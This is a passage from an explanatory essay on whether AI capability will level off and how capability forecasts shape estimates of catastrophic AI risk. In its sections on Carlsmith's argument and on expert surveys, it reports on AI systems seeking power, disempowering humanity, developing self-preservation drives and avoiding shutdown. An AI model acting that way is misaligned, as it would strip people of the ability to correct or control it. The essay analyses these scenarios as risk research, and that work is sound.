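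In late 2024, this approach seemed to many people to have stopped working. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI later released GPT-4.5, with about ten times the pretraining of GPT-4, and soon retired it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

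These reports described something real, but they didn't show that the power law had failed. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI had usually increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT. A tenfold step was therefore only half the usual jump on a logarithmic scale. Better prediction also doesn't always make a model more useful. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Such a model would keep getting better at predicting its data without learning to do anything new.

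Gains from pretraining slowed at about the level of GPT-4. Overall progress then sped up because developers turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from later training alone.

### The price of reinforcement learning

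Reinforcement learning, the newer kind of training, may run into a cost limit much sooner. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference (computation at the time of use) takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic scale. With 100 times more inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to about 80%. With 100 times more reinforcement learning compute, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is about half as steep, so matching the first gain takes twice as many factors of ten, or about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. The 10,000 is a round number. A rise of 33 points per hundredfold increase implies about 4,300, and a later OpenAI chart,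 on which scores rose from 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase, implies about 7,400.

Ord attributes the difference to how little a model learns from each attempt in reinforcement learning. In pretraining it gets feedback on every word, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of words and find out only whether the final answer was right. He thinks reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

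Companies could afford to scale up reinforcement learning at first because they were using very little of it. The table shows how the total cost of training changes as the compute used for reinforcement learning grows, starting at 1% of the compute used for pretraining.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Increase from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
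| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first hundredfold increase roughly doubles the total, and the second multiplies it by 50. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the middle row. In October 2025, Ord concluded that another tenfold increase might bring one more jump beyond GPT-5, after which scaling would no longer be cheap. He calculates that xAI would need a million times Grok 4's training compute and five years of the world's electricity to gain as much from reinforcement learning as from a full GPT generation. Companies would be left with making models reason for longer, which adds a cost every time a model is used. If Ord is right, gains will continue past a level slightly above GPT-5, but they will be slower and more expensive.

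Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the main reply, accepts that much of the gain comes from longer reasoning but questions the figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, the lines are based on a few data points, and better training methods can make the slope steeper. The last objection matters most because the ratio is sensitive to the slope. If a new method doubled the slope for reinforcement learning, the ratio would fall from 10,000 to 100 and the disadvantage would disappear.

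Epoch AI also points out that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini generated about 43 million tokens (fragments of words) in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 generated about 5 million that December. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Lower costs don't by themselves create new abilities.

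Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* had predicted a similar constraint earlier in 2025, based on growth rates. OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as o1 and came out four months later. The article argued that if that pace continued, reinforcement learning would account for much of total training compute by 2026. Compute for reinforcement learning could then grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year, and progress might slow.

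The catching up seems to have happened on time, at least at xAI. Companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to check whether growth then fell to fourfold. But progress had not visibly slowed by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra's ECI score was still on trend. Epoch AI had allowed for this, since better data and algorithms might have caused more of the early gains than compute did. Astra's score also counts somewhat against Ord's expectation, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining or longer reasoning.

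### Training runs that flatten

An individual run of reinforcement learning does level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to measure how. They trained models mostly on mathematics problems and tested them on 1,000 similar problems held back from training. The share of attempts that succeeded, *R*, followed an S-shaped curve,

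*R* = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*B*</sup>).

Here *R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting success rate, *A* is the ceiling, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* measures how steeply it improves. Suppose *R*<sub>0</sub> is 21%, *A* is 61%, and *B* is 2. The model reaches 41% at *C*<sub>mid</sub>, 57% with three times that compute, and 60.6% with ten times. Another tenfold increase in compute adds less than half a percentage point.

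Khatri and colleagues fitted one of these curves to the first 50,000 hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that such forecasts were more reliable for some training mixtures and subjects than for others.

But the ceiling depends on the model and the method. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in one layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling, and so did larger batches of problems. A larger model had a much higher ceiling, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth as much reinforcement learning. Each run ends in a plateau, but the field would reach one only if developers ran out of ways to raise the ceiling, and the formula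 doesn't show how many remain.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

There would be a firmer ceiling if reinforcement learning could only bring out abilities that pretraining had already produced. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving it at least once is

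1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

After reinforcement learning, models did better than the original "base" models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows how this can happen, using invented numbers for a test with two problems.

| Model | Success per attempt, easy problem | Success per attempt, hard problem | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
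|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 80% | 0.1% | 40% | 61% |

Training made the model more reliable by concentrating it on approaches that usually work, but the model almost lost a rarer approach that the hard problem needed. Yue and colleagues also checked that the base models weren't just guessing. They looked at six very hard competition problems that one base model had solved and for which they could judge its reasoning. The model had produced at least one solution with sound reasoning for five of them.

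One reason for this limit is that reinforcement learning gets no signal from a problem the model always fails. The usual method compares each attempt with the average of a group, and if all the attempts score zero, none is better than average. To get around this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, showed the model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near or beyond the edge of its ability, then used ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds of this, models solved 9.8 percentage points more problems in 256 attempts than their base models did. Reinforcement learning without the teacher left them 0.5 points worse.

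This is a real gain, but the new ideas came from the teacher, which fits Yue and colleagues' own finding that models can acquire new abilities by training on a stronger model's solutions. The most capable model has no stronger model to learn from, although human experts could still write solutions for it.

Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone could either reduce or increase the number of problems that models solved within 1,024 attempts. It usually reduced the number for mathematics problems, but on a planning task where the base model rarely succeeded, it raised the share solved from 34% to 51%. They also compared the strategies that one model used on 240 questions before and after training. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies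 weren't necessarily new, because a strategy that the base model uses 2% of the time would be absent from 16 attempts 72% of the time.

Even if reinforcement learning adds no new abilities, gains may level off only at a high level. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, too rarely for sampling to reveal the ability in practice. If training raises success on each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time, using only steps it could already take. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that performance on short problems levels off near the best of a few hundred attempts by the base model. On long tasks, a model could go far beyond that before running out of abilities to combine, and a better base model would raise the limit again.

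### Data, chips, power and money

Good text is limited. By one rough estimate, pretraining the largest systems of 2028 to 2030 could use more than 1,000 trillion tokens counting repeats, of which perhaps 200 to 300 trillion would be distinct, and there isn't enough natural text for that. Reinforcement learning needs hard problems whose answers a computer can check, and these could run short too. Developers can repeat text, generate more of it or get models to learn more from each example, so a shortage would probably reduce the returns to compute without ending them.

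According to *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, the systems that companies were building to train leading models in 2026 had about 160 times the raw computing power of those used in 2022, which is growth by a factor of 3.55 a year. Much of that growth came from increased spending, which can't keep rising indefinitely. Once spending levels off, compute can grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar. If that rose 40% a year, the next 160-fold increase would take 15 years instead of four.

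The supply of chips is already growing more slowly than that. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Leading companies can outgrow the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their combined use grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would go from using a quarter of it to using all of it in about three years. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI's share is likely to grow rapidly over the next few years, after which further scaling would require an economic transformation.

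Spending on AI infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Three more doublings would take it above 11%. Power is a related constraint. Some forecasters had expected a system using five gigawatts by 2028, which is about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Training also competes with paying customers for the same chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the number the world could serve is growing three- to fourfold.

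These limits suggest that progress would slow starting around 2028 to 2030 but not stop, because chips and algorithms would keep improving. It is hard to predict how capable AI would be by then. If capability kept rising by 14 ECI points a year until a slowdown began at the end of 2028, it would be more than 30 points above Astra's level, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Shortages of chips and power therefore don't give much reason to expect AI to level off near its present ability.

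### Objections to the design of language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that language models aren't a route to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is about errors. A language model writes one token at a time, and if each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, then

chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right = (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

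This chance shrinks exponentially with length, so long tasks should almost always fail unless *e* is tiny. If the length of an answer is proportional to the time a task takes people, we can test this against METR's results. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, so with a constant risk of irretrievable error it should succeed on 25% of 24-hour tasks, but METR's fitted curve gives 40%. The longest time horizon also grew about 200-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, so either *e* fell enormously or, more likely, models learned to notice and repair their mistakes. LeCun's formula is right if errors are permanent, but many can be fixed, as when a coding agent runs the tests, sees a failure and corrects the fault.

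LeCun's other main argument is that text doesn't teach a system enough about how the physical world works, and that a system needs to predict the consequences of its actions to plan well. If so, language models should do much worse at physical tasks than at written ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated two-minute time horizon for making coffee suggests that they do. If LeCun is right about the cause, language models would level off at a low level in physical work. They could still become very capable at research, hacking or persuasion, the abilities that matter most to the argument about risk.

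Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall and argued in 2024 that language models had reached diminishing returns. Those claims have failed as forecasts of overall capability. His more specific claim is that neural networks generalise badly beyond the kinds of examples they were trained on, and that reliable reasoning requires combining them with explicit symbols and rules. He would therefore expect neural networks alone to fail at unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve.

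This objection looked strong in mid-2025 but is weaker now. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* reported a best score of 8.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and concluded that general intelligence still needed new ideas. By September 2026, Astra had scored 62.7% on the next benchmark in the series, ARC-AGI-3, even with the standard harness. That makes it hard to argue that systems built around language models can't handle new problems of this kind.

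Marcus could answer that these systems are no longer pure neural networks, since they write and run programs, keep notes and search among possible answers. ARC Prize had described o3 as partly a blend of deep learning and program synthesis, the search for a program that solves the problem. That may prove part of his theory right, but it removes the reason to expect a plateau, because a limit on networks alone doesn't limit what companies can build if they can add whatever a network lacks.

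### Tasks that leave little room for improvement

The task itself can also limit performance. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They contrast these tasks with chess, where human limitations leave machines much room to do better.

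The case for a ceiling is clearest in forecasting. A standard measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, then

expected score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even when a forecaster makes perfect use of the evidence they have. For an event with a 70% chance, it is 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, and a perfect one improves on that by less than 5%. Finding more evidence can reduce the remaining uncertainty. Suppose a machine finds a clue that splits such events evenly into those with a 90% chance and those with a 50% chance. Its expected score falls to 0.17. The limit on gains therefore depends on how much useful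 evidence people overlook, and a better reasoner might find a lot of it.

AI has since won a Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament for people on the Metaculus website. This shows that AI can compete with the best individual forecasters, but one tournament involves a good deal of luck, and the winner may have only a small lead. The win also doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction where it was strongest, for teams of trained forecasters with simple software.

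*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donors may have been glad to give, so this doesn't quite test whether AI can persuade people to act against their interests. But an advantage this large over professional persuaders is hard to reconcile with a general ceiling near the level of trained people.

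If such ceilings exist, gains would level off at about trained human level or somewhat above it, and only on particular tasks. AI could still do harm in those fields, because a system no more persuasive than a good canvasser could talk to millions of people at once. And Carlsmith's version of the argument that alignment is difficult requires only that systems surpass the best people at some of the tasks that confer power.

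### AI that does AI research

AI could also counteract these limits by speeding up AI research. Suppose every 1% improvement in AI leads to a further improvement of *f*%. That produces another *f*²%, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − *f*)% if *f* is less than 1. The feedback doubles the original gain if *f* is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten if *f* is 0.9. If *f* is 1 or more, the improvements continue until something else stops them.

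Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the feedback wasn't yet self-sustaining, meaning that *f* was still below 1. Feedback of that strength could hide a slowdown for a while. For example, if growth in compute halved while *f* rose from zero to 0.5, overall progress would continue at the same speed. But it would still stop if compute stopped growing.

Current signs are mixed. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month, but their use of AI may rise much faster than what they discover. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic nearly doubled in speed is more direct evidence, though outsiders can't check it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's answer to whether AI could automate AI research was "Not yet".

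The main obstacle may be a shortage of chips for experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who guessed that the company's Gemini programme would go about five times faster with ten times more compute. If that is typical, a company that automated its researchers without getting more chips would soon have more ideas than it could test. AI could help by designing experiments that need less compute or choosing better ones, and *f* depends on how far it can do so. Even a self-sustaining process would eventually run into limits on chips and power, but gains would then level off at a far higher point than if they had done so before AI could improve itself.

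### Deliberate pauses

Companies or governments could also stop the gains on purpose. With a pause, people would choose the level, and could choose one at which they can still check what AI systems do. Natural limits would stop gains at that level only by coincidence.

A pause holds capability down only while it lasts. If companies stopped training larger models for two years but the supply of computing power kept growing 2.5 times a year, they would have over six times as much when they resumed. Researchers might also have found better methods. Capability could then jump, without the small steps between generations that gradualists rely on. A pause that also limited the stock of chips would reduce this risk but be harder to agree on and enforce.

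A temporary pause would only delay gains in capability. For gains to level off, the pause would have to be lasting and cover every leading developer. If one company stopped alone, its rivals would continue, and one of them would have the most capable system. Developers would also have to know when they had reached the capability level at which they meant to stop. With a model as hard to measure as GPT-5.6 Sol, they could easily stop too late.

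## How do capability forecasts change estimates of AI risk?

Whether and where AI capability levels off affects risk only if some levels are more dangerous than others. An estimate of risk therefore combines a forecast of how capable AI will become with a judgement about the danger at each level. Two people can reach the same estimate despite disagreeing about both capability and danger, or agree about capability and reach estimates more than a hundred times apart.

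### Adding up the levels

Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the chance that AI capability ends up at level *i*, and *r*<sub>i</sub> the chance of catastrophe if it does, counting anything that goes wrong on the way there. Then

total risk = Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> × *r*<sub>i</sub>.

The table combines two capability forecasts with three views of how risk varies with capability. Both forecasts cover three possible final levels of AI capability: near today's, about as good as human experts, and far beyond human experts. Forecast A gives these levels chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and forecast B gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. All the figures are illustrative.

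| Risk as capability rises | Near today | Expert level | Far beyond | Total, forecast A | Total, forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 1% | 5% | 30% | 8% | 19.6% |
| Stays the same | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Falls | 5% | 3% | 1% | 3.6% | 2% |

The first forecast gives a total risk of 0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 8%. Both forecasts assign the same probability to expert-level AI, so their totals always differ by 0.4 × (risk from AI far beyond expert level − risk from AI near today's level). If those two risks are equal, the totals are the same. If AI becomes safer as it becomes more capable, the forecast of a plateau gives the higher total.

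Most people who worry about AI have the first row in mind, partly because more capable systems would have more access and be better at sabotage. The last row would hold only if systems that better understood what people want also had better motives. Estimates of the risk at each capability level should also account for how AI would reach that level. For example, if AI far surpasses people, it will probably have done much of the safety research along the way, which could make the top level less dangerous than it looks now.

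### Where capability enters Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith splits risk similarly. His first premise is that AI will reach a dangerous level of capability by 2070, and the other five together determine the risk if it does. A plateau in capabilities would affect the first premise differently from the other five.

| Premise | Effect of a plateau |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at an affordable cost, systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at some tasks that confer it | False if AI levels off below that standard |
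| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | Weaker if the systems are barely better than people |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but look attractive | Unclear, because capability may make goals harder or easier to specify |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | Weaker, because less capable systems do less damage |
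| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Much weaker, because people can still resist |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | None |

Each premise assumes the ones before it, so the overall probability is the product of six probabilities. Suppose someone gives premise 1 a probability of 80% and the other five a combined probability of 6.25%, for an overall probability of 5%. If they come to expect a plateau and lower premise 1 to 20%, the overall probability falls to 1.25%. If they also halve premise 5, because they expect any systems that pass the threshold to only just pass it, the overall probability falls to about 0.6%.

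A forecast that makes premise 1 very unlikely can therefore lower the total risk estimate almost to zero, but a forecast that makes it more likely can raise the total by only a limited amount. Someone who thinks premise 1 is 70% likely can raise the total by at most 43% by becoming certain of it. Carlsmith's own estimate of the total rose from about 5% in April 2021 to more than 10% by May 2022. If premise 1 starts above 50%, doubling the total also requires raising the probability of later premises.

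### What forecasters are predicting

The most alarming recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail a scenario in which AI surpasses people in 2027. They considered that the most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

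In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

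Their biggest reason for changing the forecast was METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. They take this to mean that AI itself has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. A miss that large is a reason both to change the forecast and to trust the model less. Their estimates for the arrival of the superhuman researcher now range from February 2027, using the old model restricted to cases that match METR's figure, to mid-2028, using the speed-ups that AI companies' staff report.

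The evidence is also weaker than the forecast suggests. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), OpenAI published richer data on its own research and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar metric. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and thinks some people are treating a possibility as the baseline.

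Academic researchers forecast later dates. Since 2016, the organisation AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the fourth round, published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and kept 1,580 responses. The typical respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. But when asked about automating every occupation, the typical respondent gave a 50% chance by 2098.

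| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers preferable to the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus and Manifold, two forecasting sites, combined | By December 2025 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 50% by 2030 |
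| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Every task done better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Every occupation automated | 50% by 2098 |

The combined figure for the two sites comes from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which also warns that most experts don't seem to have thought much about such forecasts. The last two rows support that warning, because their dates are 56 years apart even though a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. The academics' 2042 and the forecasting sites' 2030 are only 12 years apart, so comparing dates makes little sense without also comparing definitions.

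How much measured progress a milestone requires is just as uncertain. The AI Futures Project originally based its forecasts on METR's time horizon, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

The AI Impacts survey is also almost two years old and probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at these conferences. Its dates may well be too late, judging by Todd's (2026) comparison of forecasts with 18 months of actual progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was,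 and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a little. Eighteen months is a short record, though, and we can't infer from the pace of progress whether AI capabilities have a ceiling.

None of these dates can be used directly to calculate risk. A median of 2042 puts half the probability before that year but doesn't show how the other half is divided between later years and never. Two forecasters with that median could therefore disagree greatly about how capable AI will eventually become. One might be sure that AI will reach the forecast level by 2060, while the other gives a 45% chance that it never will.

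### Do forecasts explain the disagreement about risk?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studied this question in 2023 by bringing together eleven AI experts who were "concerned" about AI risk and eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes how the two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the project, and the median skeptic spent 80.

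The concerned participants and the skeptics ended the study almost as far apart as they began. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

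The skeptics gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and the concerned group gave it 88%, so this forecast explains little of the gap between their risk estimates. Powerful AI here means AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains. If a catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing each group's risk estimate by its forecast gives a conditional risk of about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group. These figures are rough because they divide one median by another, but swapping the two forecasts would barely change them.

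The groups did disagree about higher levels of capability, and Rosenberg and colleagues list the time until AI is far beyond people in all relevant domains as a main source of their disagreement. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. But that question is about power as well as ability, so someone who expected people to stay in control of very capable AI would also give a late date. The other main sources of disagreement all concern conditional risk: how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for them to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

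The gap nearly closes over a longer period. The concerned group gave a median 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. The typical skeptic spread the risk over many centuries, which fits the group's general view that the world usually changes slowly.

Progress in most AI capabilities wouldn't have changed many minds. The researchers looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the groups' risk estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. Common topics such as AI's near-term economic effects mattered less.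 An advance in capability can even lower risk estimates indirectly. Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried cited the greater attention policymakers and the public had paid to the risk since GPT-4's release.

These findings come from 22 people whom the researchers chose because they disagreed. Among AI experts more generally, views about capability and risk do seem to be correlated. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, with a response rate of about 10%. He defined AGI as AI that is better at science, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. The table gives average agreement with some of the survey's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

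| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

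Safety researchers expect AGI sooner than the other respondents do. The groups differ even more on whether people could switch off a badly behaved AI, but hardly at all on whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only seven answered, most of them probably from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. The contrast between the groups is therefore suggestive at best.

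Field found two clusters of beliefs, one that AI is a controllable tool and the other that it is an uncontrollable agent. People's views of the risk correlated strongly with when they wanted AGI to be built, but this doesn't tell us when they expected it, and people who fear AGI naturally want it later.

He suspects that unfamiliarity causes some of the skepticism. Only 15% of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people) agreed that people can always switch AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But this may be because worried people read more about safety. Those who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation). Reading a short passage about AI risk did not clearly change people's views.

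The AI Impacts survey also shows capability forecasts and risk estimates moving together. Between 2023 and 2024, the median chance that respondents gave to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%, while the date in their median capability forecast came five years closer. The survey doesn't show that one change caused the other. Together, these studies suggest that forecasts separate people who think AGI is too distant to matter from people who don't, and that among those who expect powerful AI this century, risk estimates depend mostly on how likely they think a catastrophe would be if such AI were built.

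### The main positions

People often summarise their view as a single number, p(doom), the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that each number combines a person's views on timelines, alignment, governance and how things could go wrong. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits p(doom) into four probabilities and finds combinations that reproduce well-known estimates, from the 0% it attributes to LeCun to Yudkowsky's near 100%. It describes these combinations as rough guesses, only vaguely linked to what the experts have said.

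High risk estimates are easier to interpret than low ones. If only AI far more capable than people could cause a catastrophe, someone who puts the risk at 70% must think there is at least a 70% chance that AI becomes that capable, and at least a 70% chance of catastrophe if it does. Someone who puts the risk at 1% might think such AI is very unlikely but would certainly cause a catastrophe, or that it is certain to arrive but very likely to be safe. The table therefore lists the chance of such AI separately from the chance of catastrophe if it arrives.

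| Position | Expected capability | Risk if AI far surpasses people |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Far beyond people, unless someone stops it | Close to certain catastrophe |
| AI Futures Project | Far beyond people, probably within a few years | High on the present course |
| Belrose and Pope | Possibly strong enough to threaten civilisation | Low, because training can instil human values first |
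| Narayanan and Kapoor | Limited advantage over trained people at some important tasks | Less central, because they doubt AI will get there in this way |

Yudkowsky and Soares assign a high conditional risk because they expect AI's good behaviour to break down as its skills spread to new domains. Kokotajlo is a little less pessimistic. Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* reports that in October 2026 he gave superintelligence (AI smarter, faster and cheaper than people at everything) about a 50% chance of arriving by 2029. He also gave about a 70% chance that the present course ends in a catastrophe such as human extinction. The two estimates are consistent only because the second has no deadline, since a catastrophe caused by superintelligence can't be more likely by 2029 than superintelligence itself.

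Belrose and Pope are among the researchers who take the prospect of very powerful AI seriously but think alignment is tractable, and they put the risk of extinction from AI at about 1%. Confirmation that AI capabilities had plateaued could therefore lower their estimate by about one percentage point at most. It would greatly lower the estimates of Yudkowsky, Soares and Kokotajlo if the plateau came early enough.

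Narayanan and Kapoor would be the most surprised if capability kept climbing on every task. They might still not become very worried, because they also expect ordinary controls such as audits, monitoring and restricted access to work. LeCun's estimate of the risk also depends on more than his capability forecast. His objections are to language models, so they don't rule out powerful AI of some other design. To put the risk near zero, he must also think that such AI would be safe or controllable.

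Some public warnings combine a forecast of AI's capabilities and a prediction about its behavior that are hard to separate. Mother Jones reports that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, told an audience in November 2026 that there was a "reasonable chance" of being on course for a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Someone who disagrees might doubt that AI will be capable enough by then, or might accept that it will be but doubt that it would do such a thing.

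### A later date or a lower ceiling

Many arguments about forecasts concern when AI will reach some level, and a delay reduces risk differently from a plateau. Suppose the 30% risk at the highest level applies if AI gets there in 2030, and that each additional ten years of safety research halves that risk. Under forecast B, arrival in 2040 instead of 2030 would cut the total risk from 19.6% to 10.6%. Replacing forecast B with forecast A, with arrival still in 2030, would cut it from 19.6% to 8%.

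The lower ceiling and the delay reduce the total by similar amounts, but the lower ceiling does so even if nobody acts. If the extra decade produced no useful research, the total would still be 19.6%. The AI Futures Project proposes postponing superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040, and opening AI training and data centres to scientists and auditors so that the time is useful.

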